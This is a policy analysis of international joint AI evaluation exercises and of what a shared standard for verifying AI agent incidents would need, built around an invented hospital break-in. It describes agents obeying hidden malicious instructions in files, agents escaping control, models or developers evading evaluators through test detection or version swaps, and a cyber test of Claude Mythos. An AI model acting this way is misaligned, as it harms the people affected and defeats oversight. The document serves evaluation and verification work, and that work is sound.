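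This calculation treats the two tests as independent, although both teams used the same questions. If the wrong answers in both tests tended to fall on the same hard questions, chance is an even less likely explanation for the difference. The worked examples may explain part of it, since the two teams that shared theirs got scores only 0.2 points apart.

A gap of 1.6 points does not matter for judging whether the model can do school maths, but it is large relative to the error rates. The British team found an error rate of 5.2 per cent, almost one and a half times the American team's 3.6 per cent. Evaluators who count rare failures, such as escapes from a test environment, also work with low rates, where a small gap in points can be a large relative difference.

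On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text, the teams deliberately used different prompts. The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3 out of 100. The Singaporean team added four examples, and the model scored 77.5. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its much more detailed instructions, and the model scored 82.7.

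Debugging could not remove these differences because each score was accurate for the prompt that produced it. The teams' remedy was to report the range of scores across prompting strategies. After an incident, though, the highest score would usually be the best guide to what the model can do. A government that had seen only the British figure would have underestimated this model by more than nine points.

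The American team, working alone, also ran a third benchmark in fourteen languages, with worked examples in English. The model did much worse in Yoruba and Swahili than in English. The members concluded that native speakers should help with such tests, and they organised the next one around language.

### Human and automated graders

The February 2025 test covered two more open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how members translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore ran the models in all ten languages, and the other members marked the answers in languages their staff knew. Australia and Japan also repeated the runs in Mandarin and Japanese to see whether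 a different computing environment changed the results. The main findings do not include how closely their figures matched Singapore's, so the exercise mostly provides evidence about how evaluators mark answers.

An AI judge, another language model instructed to grade answers, marked every answer as acceptable or unacceptable and noted whether it was a refusal. People then marked the same answers. They disagreed with the judge in 18.9 per cent of cases in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu, 10.6 per cent in Mandarin, and between 6 and 9 per cent in Farsi, French and Korean. In the other four languages the figure was 5 per cent or less.

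A low disagreement rate can hide a serious fault. On one set of 400 Japanese answers, human markers found 30 unacceptable, and the judge passed 19 of them. Because it also passed every answer the markers accepted, it disagreed with them on acceptability in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, yet it missed almost two-thirds of the unacceptable answers. On the other model's answers, it missed 40 out of 81. The Japanese team thought the judge promising as a screening tool because it raised no false alarms. But missed cases are a greater concern than false alarms for an investigator looking for a few harmful actions in thousands of transcripts.

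The judge often misjudged answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. When asked whether a named person's lock of hair could be used for a DNA test, one model mentioned legal and ethical considerations, then explained what the test would need. The human marker rejected the answer for including that detail, but the judge accepted it because of the warning.

The true disagreement may have been larger than the published figures, because annotators could see which model had written an answer and how the judge had assessed it. The Japanese team recommended hiding both in future.

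Human markers also disagreed with each other. When a model listed ways for a rogue agent to disable copyright enforcement, it gave similar answers in English and French. The English marker thought them too vague to act on, but the French marker disagreed. Canada's evaluators marked the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that a prompt about copying *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything because T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Still, Vij and colleagues attributed more than 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and another language to real differences in the answers rather than to the markers.

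Britain led a smaller cybersecurity strand, in which members agreed on prompts and software before they started. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits this with a faster review than in November, when teams had to reconcile their methods afterwards. This is the most direct evidence from the joint tests that preparation saves time, but the summary does not give the hours saved, and the two exercises differed in other ways.

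### Agents in nine languages

The July 2025 test moved from chatbots to agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how two models handled 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email and file search. Some tasks were plainly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. In others, a file the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction, or the request was ordinary but easy to handle badly, such as posting a batch of tweets when one contained a password. An agent passed if it acted safely, but refusing an ordinary request counted as a failure.

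The larger model, Model A, passed about 33 to 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46 per cent. The smaller Model B passed 14 to 35 per cent.

These percentages are imprecise. If the 156 tasks are treated as a random sample of the similar tasks the testers might have written, a pass rate of 46 per cent has a standard error of √(0.46 × 0.54 / 156), or 4 points. The 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times that, about 8 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38 to 54 per cent. If two teams each wrote their own 156 tasks, their results would have to differ by about 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Cutting the margin to 2 points would take about 2,400 tasks.

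By this rough measure, even the gap between Model A's 57.1 per cent in English and 47.4 per cent in Farsi could be due to chance. The Farsi tasks were translations of the English ones, so comparing results task by task would be more precise. But each model attempted each task only once in each language, and some results would probably change on a second run. Seah and colleagues warn that the sample is too small for firm conclusions and give more weight to patterns of behaviour than to exact figures.

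Some differences came from how the teams tallied their results. In the same report, the Canadian team's chapter gives Model A's overall pass rate in English as 57.1 per cent and the French team's chapter gives it as 60 per cent, for what seem to be the same runs. Perhaps one team left out tasks that it could not score.

A high pass rate could also mean that the models were not competent enough to complete a harmful task. Both models resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team found that the agents were worse at operating the translated tools, so they often started harmful tasks but failed to finish them. The team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable in it. An investigator who tries to reproduce a break-in with tools that do not quite work could likewise clear a model that failed only because of the tools.

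Grading was harder than in February. Human markers disagreed with one AI judge in about 23 per cent of cases on average and with the other in about 28 per cent, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Depending on the language, the rates ranged from 15 to 36 per cent for the first judge and from 23 to 41 per cent for the second. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin both were stricter than the human markers. One task told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified this request as harmless.

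Models, tasks and languages all changed between February and July, so the higher figures do not prove that agents are harder to grade, although that seems likely. The organisers also moved the judges' verdicts off the main marking sheet, which may have made people less inclined to agree with the judges.

Some of the trouble came from the tasks themselves. Markers had to decide whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. When they were unsure, some chose pass or fail and others recorded that the question did not apply. Seah and colleagues conclude that evaluators should settle such cases before the runs begin. After a real incident, evaluators might similarly have to decide whether an agent with a valid password had permission to open a database, and both governments would have a stake in the answer.

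### Hacking tests with the settings changed

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the July test's cybersecurity strand. They tested two open-weight models, labelled E and F, on hacking puzzles from two collections, Cybench with 40 tasks and Intercode with 79. In each puzzle, an agent has to find a hidden string of text. The teams started from a common set-up of ten attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one setting at a time.

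Several changes made little difference. Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, although Model E had reached its limit in about 81 per cent of its failed attempts at Cybench. In the November maths test, however, a token limit had contributed to Singapore's low score. Teams therefore cannot assume that the settings that matter in one test will be the same in the next. Seah and colleagues recommend quickly trying different settings on a few typical tasks before each full evaluation, and they warn that more capable models might make better use of a higher token limit.

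Removing one of the agents' tools also had only a small effect, because the agents found workarounds. Without the tool for running Python programs, they ran Python from the command line. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who has to reproduce an incident without knowing exactly which tools the agent had.

Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected the two models differently. Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39 per cent between the lowest and highest temperatures, while Model F's changed much less. The team that analysed this suspected that other settings were already limiting the variety of Model F's output. The report's list of key findings swaps the two models, describing Model F as declining and Model E as largely unaffected, and UK AISI repeats the error in its summary. Such a swap does little harm in a methods paper, but it would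 be very serious in a finding about which company's model broke into a hospital.

The repeated attempts are especially relevant to reproducing an incident. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, and Model E did the same on 39. A team that tried one of these tasks once could have honestly reported either success or failure. Repetition reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since an agent that succeeds one time in five will still fail ten times in a row about 11 per cent of the time. In these tests the uncertainty in the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five may be enough to compare models across many tasks, but reproducing one particular break-in, which might be rare, would need many more.

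Faults in the test environment caused some of the failures. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's. In one Intercode task the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, and that error directly caused four failures out of ten. In another the agent could not download a file that people could open in an ordinary browser. The scores probably understate what the two models could do, although a stronger model might have found a way round these obstacles. A team that rebuilds a hospital's network in a hurry should expect to make similar mistakes, and most of these mistakes would make it seem that the suspected model was not responsible.

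The three evaluators divided the variations and the analysis between them, so their work does not show whether they would have reached the same scores working separately. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) coded each member's role in all three joint tests. They found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Some other members also ran tests or variations, but many mainly translated, marked and interpreted.

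### The same scenarios in two separate environments

In a November 2026 paper, Adan and colleagues could find no joint test published by the Network since July 2025. In its account of the members' July 2026 meeting in Seoul, the AI Security Institute mentions plans for further work on agents, but no new joint test or incident drill.

South Korea and Singapore went further by themselves. They agreed on a set of office and customer-service scenarios, then each institute separately built its own environment and ran the scenarios in it. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports that they did this to see whether the environment affected the findings. This is the closest published exercise to two governments checking each other's work on an agent.

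The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports results from 11 scenarios. These tested whether agents would leak private data while doing routine jobs, such as handling a refund or preparing for a new employee's arrival, when nobody was attacking them. Two institutes each ran every scenario ten times with each of three models, for a total of 660 runs. Each scenario had between 5 and 15 criteria, some for doing the job correctly and others for handling the data safely.

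| Measure | Singapore: models A / B / C | South Korea: models A / B / C |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that met every safety criterion | 57% / 36% / 14% | 35% / 14% / 3% |
| Runs that were fully correct and fully safe | 39% / 14% / 2% | 8% / 3% / 0% |
| Safety criteria met, across all runs | 84% / 70% / 64% | 79% / 60% / 60% |
| Safety criteria that never came into play | 5% / 12% / 26% | 16% / 18% / 82% |

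Both institutes ranked the models in the same order on the first two measures, but their scores differed widely. Model A did its job correctly and safely in 39 per cent of Singapore's runs and only 8 per cent of Korea's. The institutes attributed the gap to differences in their set-ups and in the scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools. For example, both used a second model to play the user, but in Korea's version the agent had to call this user as if it were a tool, while Singapore's software passed messages between the two automatically.

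The size of the disagreement depends on the measure. For Model A, the institutes differ by 22 points on the share of fully safe runs but by only 5 on the share of safety criteria met, because failing a single criterion stops a run from counting as fully safe. The last row of the table also calls for caution, because some safety criteria can't be checked when an agent does too little. For example, if an agent never sends an email, nobody can check whether the email would have leaked anything. In Korea's runs, Model C got so little done that 82 per cent of its safety criteria never applied, so the 60 per cent it scored on the rest means very little.

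Careful wording seems to have helped with grading. The institutes wrote criteria as factual yes-or-no questions, such as whether any email disclosed an API key (a password for software), rather than broader questions about "sensitive information". People checked a tenth of the runs and disagreed with the AI judge on 6 to 7 per cent of its judgements about correctness and 18 per cent of those about safety. The safety figure was the same in both countries. In some of its errors, the judge recorded a violation when an agent had looked at private data but not disclosed it.

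### What would carry over to an incident

In the hospital case, team A reproduced the break-in in 2 of 50 runs (4 per cent) and team B in 20 of 50 (40 per cent). The gap between Korea and Singapore on Model A is almost as wide, even though the two institutes were friendly, had designed the scenarios together and had no reason to mislead each other. So a government that receives a much lower figure than its own should not treat it as a sign of bad faith. But because honest teams can differ this much, a team that wanted to protect its own country's company could choose a set-up that produces a low figure and blame the difference on method.

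How much the disagreement matters depends on the claim. B's 20 successes, if genuine, show that the model has the capability, whatever A found. If investigators suspect two different models, they want to know which one takes the hospital route more often. Korea and Singapore's agreement on rankings is encouraging here, but their three models differed so greatly in ability that they were easy to rank. Claims that a fix works are the most vulnerable to error, because a faulty tool or a missing file can stop the break-in and look exactly like a working fix.

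Smaller gaps may be due to chance. If A had reproduced the break-in twice in 50 runs and B six times, the teams might spend days looking for a cause that did not exist, because two identical set-ups would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. A team that knows this will run more trials before it searches the code, and joint tests are an easy way to learn it.

The most valuable thing the teams practised was finding the cause of a disagreement. In November 2024 they traced a gap of more than six points to a parser and a token limit, two places an official would not think to look. They could do this because each team shared its code and logs. If they had exchanged only scores, they would have learned little more than that their results differed.

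They also had weeks for the work. The published account does not list the debugging time separately, so the problem may have taken an afternoon or two weeks to fix. Any deadlines seem to have come from the diplomatic calendar. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) links the three tests to meetings in San Francisco, Paris and Vancouver. Even so, the July teams ran short of time and tested only two alternative prompts. The teams also chose models that were easy to get. Most were open-weight, and none was an unreleased system whose developer had just come under investigation.

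Evaluators can work faster if they agree on software in advance, as the members did in February, but two teams that run the same code also share its bugs. The wrong file name in the Intercode task would have caused failures in every country that used the task, and the matching results would have looked like confirmation. Separate environments like Korea's and Singapore's take longer to reconcile, but agreement between them is much stronger evidence. With enough time, two governments could use a shared set-up to get a quick answer, then check that answer with an independent one.

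The joint tests have also given some members much more practice than others. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three tests, although both contributed in other ways, and Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the July test. The documents do not show whether either country wanted a larger role. If the hospital were in Nairobi, Kenya's evaluator might have to ask another member to run the test, and the AI judges would be working in Kiswahili, the language in which they are least reliable.

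The United States took part in the first two tests but not in the July one, the Network's only joint test that concentrated on agents. The cyber teams in that test did use a version of Cybench built by CAISI, the American evaluator. But the agents in the break-ins of 2026 came from American companies, and the published record does not yet show CAISI working through a disagreement about an agent's behaviour with the partners most likely to contact it during an incident.

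## What a shared verification standard must cover and what can be disclosed

The United States has contributed more to the Network's written guidance than to its tests of agents. The guidance consists of a list of principles from February 2026 and a 20-page document from July 2026 that relies heavily on an American draft. Both cover planned tests of a model that is not under suspicion. An evaluator investigating a break-in could use much of this advice, but would also need rules for handling evidence, stating confidence and protecting secrets.

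### What the members have agreed

The February list has eight principles. Besides the points about method, members agreed that an evaluator should decide whether to measure a model's best or ordinary performance, report each evaluation separately, and write headline findings that policymakers can follow. The AI Security Institute also published five open questions. Two bear directly on incidents: how to test a whole AI system rather than the model alone, and what information evaluators should share. The others concern report templates, priorities for evaluators with limited resources, and whether a test needs a theory of how what it measures could lead to harm.

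*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, follows the order of an evaluator's work. The evaluator first writes down the purpose of the test and exactly what it should measure, then looks for a suitable benchmark and checks whether it is too easy or whether the model may have seen the questions in training. The evaluator then sets the protocol, which covers prompts, settings and scoring. Scoring should be the same for every model in a comparison, but prompts may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model can hide another's abilities.

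For elicitation, the members recommend splitting the test questions into three sets. Testers explore with perhaps two to five questions, tune their prompts and settings on 70 to 80 per cent, and save the other 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. Someone who tries fifty prompts on the same questions will probably find one that happens to suit those questions, and the score will be too high. The members consider this one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation.

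The later steps are closer to ordinary software engineering. Evaluators number each version of their code, start with small trial runs, and keep full logs with the model version, provider and settings. While the test runs, they read transcripts for bugs, cheating and signs that the model has detected the test. They also compare early results with published scores, since a provider may be serving a degraded copy of the model.

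Much of this comes from NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests that CAISI released on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until the end of March. The Network took its three design principles (comparability, resemblance to real use and controlling costs) from the draft and refers readers to it for detail at almost every step. The Network cites the initial version, so later American revisions could make the two documents inconsistent.

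Researchers at Princeton University told NIST that the draft focused too much on accuracy and should treat reliability as a separate objective. Their point applies strongly to incidents, because investigators need to know both whether an agent can do something and how often it does.

Two software packages, Inspect from Britain's AISI and Moonshot from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, put the advice into practice. Both send questions to a model, handle errors, record the results and include many public benchmarks. If teams in two countries use the same package, they can read each other's logs without converting them. This would save time in an investigation, although the package would not convert the hospital's access logs.

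### What the document leaves out

The members limited the document to automated tests, mostly of capability, that use existing benchmarks. They excluded tests of agents, safeguards and propensity (how a model tends to behave), as well as the interpretation of results, expert assessments, studies of how much a model helps its users, and advice on building new tests. They chose this scope because new evaluators will probably begin with automated tests and because guidance on agents exists elsewhere, including in the NIST draft.

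The hospital's investigators would need most of what the members excluded. The suspect is an agent, so the test result depends on its tools and the test environment as well as the model. A capability test can show that the agent was able to break in, but only a propensity test can show whether it tends to do so without being told to, which helps to distinguish an escape from an attack that somebody ordered. If a criminal may have rented the agent, investigators also need a safeguard test of whether it would have refused the criminal's request and how hard the refusal was to get around.

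The copy of the hospital's network would be a new test, and the document does not explain how to build one. Interpreting results is also outside its scope. If one team reproduces the break-in in 2 of 50 runs and the other in 20, the debugging advice may help them find out why, but they will have no guidance from the document when ministers ask what they can conclude.

Some of these gaps may close. According to the AI Security Institute, the members plan to focus their next guidance on agents. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a separate American draft from August on how organisations can build their own tests, including tests of agents. Neither plan mentions incidents.

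### What an incident standard would add

A shared standard must cover **the exact model and its settings**. A product name is not enough, because providers can serve the same model with different capabilities, for instance after compressing its weights to save money. The July document therefore already calls for evaluators to record the provider and settings. An incident record would also need to include the agent's instructions, tools and permissions, and whether its safeguards were on.

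Companies may object that precise version details reveal how they built the model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) suggests giving each version an arbitrary identifier that contains no information about it. Two governments could then at least confirm that they were discussing the same version. Recording every setting would still not guarantee an exact replay, because a model's answers can vary between runs even with the randomness setting at zero.

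**Log format and custody.** In the hospital case, the company, its testing contractor and the hospital may each hold part of the evidence, and each has some reason to fear blame. A standard would specify who copies the logs, when, and where the original stays. Whoever copies a file should immediately compute its hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the file, and send it to the other government the same day. Investigators can then show later that nobody has edited the log since, though not that it hadn't been falsified before it was copied. The standard should also require each side to report how far its clocks were off, since much of the case linking the agent to the break-in depends on matching times.

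**A reproduction protocol.** The protocol should require two sets of runs, one with the original instructions unchanged and one with the best elicitation the teams can manage, and report them separately. Improving the prompts until the agent breaks in shows that it can, but the test then no longer matches what happened. If the agent fails with the original instructions, the testers may only have been unlucky. The members' advice about separate question sets also needs adapting, because there is only one hospital. The teams could build several variants of its network, tune on some of them and keep the rest for the final runs.

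The teams should also set the number of runs beforehand, because rare events take many runs to observe. If the agent takes a route 1 per cent of the time, they need about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. So they first have to agree on the lowest rate that would matter to them.

Each of the four claims needs its own confidence rating. Suppose the suspected model takes the hospital route in 18 of 60 runs and a rival company's model does so in 12 of 60. The first result is good evidence that the suspected model is capable of taking that route, but weak evidence that it was responsible. It is only 0.30/0.20, or 1.5, times as likely to take the route as the rival, so an investigator who initially thought the two models equally likely to be responsible should raise their confidence that it was the suspected model from 50 to only 60 per cent. The gap between the two rates could also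 easily be due to chance. Matching commands in the company's and hospital's logs might raise the investigator's confidence above 95 per cent.

In February 2026, NIST published AI 800-3, which describes statistical methods that often give more precise margins of error for benchmark scores. Evaluators could use these methods for the reproduction runs, but the methods do not cover doubts about whether a log is complete or genuine. Officials would have to state those doubts in words, using a scale that both governments had agreed on.

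A shared verification standard needs a common vocabulary, and the most developed candidate comes from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an "incident" as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and a "hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

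*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no consensus definition of "incident" as of July 2025. It also separates incidents from hazards differently, counting near misses as incidents and using "hazard" for a flaw in a system before anything has happened. If an agent attacked the hospital's login page and got no further, one official could correctly report a hazard and another an incident, depending on the definition each used. Even if governments agreed on definitions, they would still have to decide when to call one another. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no working criteria for that decision and proposed a common framework.

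### The hospital record

The OECD form has 29 fields. Seven are compulsory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The table shows part of an invented record for the hospital case two weeks after the break-in, with the fields an investigation would need that the form lacks.

| Field | Entry | On the OECD form? |
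|---|---|---|
| Description | An AI agent copied patient files and created an administrator account | Compulsory |
| Relation to the AI system | Suspected direct cause | Compulsory |
| Severity and harm | Incident; critical infrastructure, fundamental rights | Compulsory |
| Date and country | Tuesday, 02:14 universal time; country B | Optional |
| System and version | Company's research agent, version identifier 7Q4 | Optional |
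| Steps to reproduce | Original instructions, then best elicitation; 60 runs of each | Optional |
| Tools, permissions and safeguards | Command line and web access; safeguards off for testing | No specific field |
| Custody of logs | Hospital's technicians copied them on Wednesday and sent the hash to A on Thursday | No specific field |
| Confidence that the break-in happened | High: access logs and backups agree | No |
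| Confidence that the model could do it | High: 18 successes in 60 runs with best elicitation; people checked the transcripts | No |
| Confidence that this model did it | Moderate: most command times match, but the company's log has a 40-minute gap | No |
| Confidence that the fix works | Low: no break-ins in 20 runs, so the true rate could still be about 14% | No |

Somebody could complete all of the form's compulsory fields without giving a date, a country or a model version. Perset and colleagues wanted a form that anyone could use, so that governments could follow patterns across countries, and they expect some authorities to make more fields compulsory. Two evaluators could adopt the form and make more of its fields compulsory too.

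The suggested answers to the compulsory question about the AI system's role include direct cause, human error and intentional misuse, which are close to a judgement about blame. B would know none of this on the first Thursday. The form also allows "other", and an agreed entry of "not yet known" there would keep an early guess from becoming the official account.

### How much evaluators can tell each other

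Almost every useful entry in this record also reveals sensitive information. For example, someone could use the steps for reproducing the break-in to attack hospitals.

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts types of information into three tiers, based on whether they contain sensitive or proprietary material and whether a leak could help others build more capable systems or threaten national security.

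| Tier | Types of information | Use in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Incident definitions; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; lessons about running an institute | Vocabulary, record format, common tools |
| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods; results on released models; pre-release results once the model is out; early research; forecasts of risk | Reproduction protocol, elicitation record, scores |
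| Keep from the full Network by default | Results before a model's release; access to unreleased models; weights and other trade secrets; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Access to a research model, company logs, the flaw in the test environment |

Thurnherr allows that institutes might still share material in the last tier with one trusted ally, or circulate a less detailed incident report. Much of the caution comes from the two institutes' dependence on companies' goodwill, and Thurnherr expects that reason to weaken if the institutes gain legal powers. The EU's AI Office, which already has such powers, might set different limits on disclosure.

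Canada's evaluator is more willing to share with other governments. In July 2026 the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposed basing disclosure on the audience. The public would get enough to understand a result, trusted bodies would get more sensitive material under controls, and developers would get the details they need to fix a fault. The institute names the Network's members among the trusted bodies that could receive records of how testers got past a model's safeguards. Computer-security teams already do something similar when they use the Traffic Light Protocol's colour labels to mark messages for different audiences.

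The Canadian institute also wants evaluators to declare conflicts of interest. In the hospital case, A's evaluator would have one, because it relies on the company under investigation for access to future models.

Both the company and the evaluator have secrets. Bucknall and colleagues describe a privacy problem as an overlap between what the model's owner wants to keep private and what the evaluator needs to know. The problem is mutual if the owner also needs to know something the evaluator wants to keep private. For example, an evaluator may want to hide its test questions so that the developer cannot train on them, while the developer wants to watch the test to check that the evaluator stays within the agreed limits. In the hospital case, B would also want to hide the weaknesses of its health network.

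### Checking a finding without full disclosure

Evaluators can reduce what they reveal in several ways, which leave different things unproved.

The easiest approach is to share methods and keep findings private. One evaluator sends another its test code, scoring rules and number of runs, and the second evaluator runs its own test. This may be possible even between rivals. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) rates research on verification methods and common protocols as easier areas for cooperation than evaluations. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) gives incident response and recovery plans as its example of a standard suited to a group that includes the United States and China.

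But B cannot confirm the event from shared methods alone. Without access to the model, B learns only that A has a sensible test. If B does get access, it can establish what the model is capable of, but it still cannot check what A found in the company's records. A full reproduction protocol for a break-in is also dangerous in itself, so Thurnherr puts detailed methods in the middle tier.

Alternatively, A's evaluator could keep the model on its own premises and run the test while B's staff watch, much as American and Soviet scientists observed measurements at each other's nuclear test sites in 1988. B could choose some of the network variants on the day, so that A could not prepare for them. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for ordinary benchmarks. Developers would submit a fixed version of a model, and a central host would test it on questions nobody had seen, then publish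 the questions and the code. NIST began a voluntary programme in summer 2026 that tests models on data their developers cannot see, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes.

The observers still cannot tell whether the model being tested is the one that broke into the hospital. Bucknall and colleagues compare this danger to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars recognised an emissions test and ran more cleanly while it lasted. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place, so it could supply a different version without needing software to detect the test. A neutral intermediary with full access to both sides could check for this, but the company and both governments would have to trust it.

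Hashes address a different suspicion, that one side changed its test after seeing the results. Before the runs, B writes down the test, the scoring rules and what would count as success, adds a long random number, and sends A the hash of the whole file. Afterwards B sends the file, and A recomputes the hash to check that it matches. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), such a commitment works because it reveals nothing about the contents and nobody can later match it to different contents. Without the random number, A could guess likely versions of a short file and hash each one until it found a match.

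This protects the timing of the test, but B could still commit to a bad test or run the test dishonestly. It could also send hashes of ten tests and reveal only the one with a convenient result, so the two sides need to count the hashes and reveal the test behind each one. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, includes hashes of unpublished test plans and a question about results that evaluators never reported.

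*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) uses hashes to keep dangerous answers permanently secret. Experts publish questions on topics such as biological weapons, along with hashes of the correct answers instead of the answers themselves. Anyone can then hash a model's answer and see whether it matches. The method works only for narrow answers, such as the name of a chemical, because changing a single character changes the hash. To slow down guessing, Bricman suggests making each hash take about a minute on one processor core, but someone with 10,000 plausible answers could still try them all on that core in a week. The method also cannot detect a model that knows the answer but gives a wrong one. It would help little with a break-in, which has no single short answer to hash.

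The most restrictive option is to exchange only a verdict. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that would keep the model hidden from the evaluator and the test hidden from the developer, and release only the final result. Existing hardware can do some of this with a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory and signs a record of the software it is running. Both sides check the signature, load the model and the test, and approve the code. The enclave then runs the test, sends out the agreed result and shuts down.

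*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an early trial by AISI and Anthropic. The test took less than two hours once they had loaded the model and the questions. But both were already public, and the model, GPT-2, was years out of date. In November 2026, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues) reported the use of an enclave to run secret tests on a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In one case, Singapore's AI Safety Institute supplied private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. In the other, staff of AVERI, an independent research institute, decrypted and graded the model's outputs, so AVERI saw considerably more than the final result.

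These trials still required a good deal of trust. The protection fails if the cloud provider and the chip maker collude against a user. Google could not open all of the model's code to inspection, and AVERI accepted this. Google's own services also signed and verified the record of what the enclave was running, although Google owned the model under test. A friendly evaluator may accept such terms, but a rival government probably would not. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that secure basic evaluations are nearly solved in theory, but that existing hardware may not be secure enough for use between states.

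Releasing only a verdict also rules out the kind of work that settled disagreements in the joint tests, because nobody outside the enclave can read the transcripts. The enclave can prove which model it tested, but not that the company's servers were running the same model on the day of the break-in. Proving that would require the company to have recorded the hash of each version when it was deployed, before anyone had a reason to lie about it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes a similar idea, in which developers keep a tamper-evident history of changes to their models.

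Two allied evaluators would probably do better to let a few cleared staff on each side read the transcripts, and to use hashes to protect the logs and the test plan. Rivals might be able to share only a hash and a verdict, which could support a claim about what a model can do but would provide very little evidence about who sent it. Both arrangements need preparation. Trask and colleagues found that computing power was no longer the main obstacle to enclave tests. Most of the delay came from legal agreements and from reviewing each other's code, and evaluators could do much of this work before an incident.

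## Whether evaluators get access in time: the incidents and disputes of 2026

Evaluators can settle legal terms and test plans before an incident, but they still need somebody to give them the model, or at least the records. Four cases from 2026 give an idea of how long getting access takes and who does the checking. In the first, a government body tested a new model's hacking abilities. In the other three, AI agents had already acted against outside people or organisations.

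### Mythos in April

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the public, other governments needed to know whether the model was as dangerous as the company claimed. According to The Indian Express, AISI was the only government body outside the United States that could test it.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. It failed a second simulation, of a network that runs industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about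 its skill with industrial systems.

The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. Claims about capability are the easiest kind to verify, and AISI already had the puzzles, the simulated networks and the scores of earlier models. AISI may also have worked on the evaluation for longer than the six days between the announcement and the findings, because it usually receives models before their developers announce them.

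The findings soon went out of date. In May, a newer version of Mythos completed the corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from 3 to 6 on the corporate network could easily be chance, since two identical models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The successes on the industrial network are more informative. An investigator who applied April's result to May's version would have wrongly concluded that the model could not complete that network.

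Other governments had no way to repeat the test. Sceptics were arguing that Anthropic had exaggerated. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, some of them pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks without causing a catastrophe. Governments that wanted an independent answer had little beyond AISI's published account. AISI shares some unpublished research with certain government agencies, but there is no record of it exchanging information about this test with another national evaluator.

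### The break-in at Hugging Face

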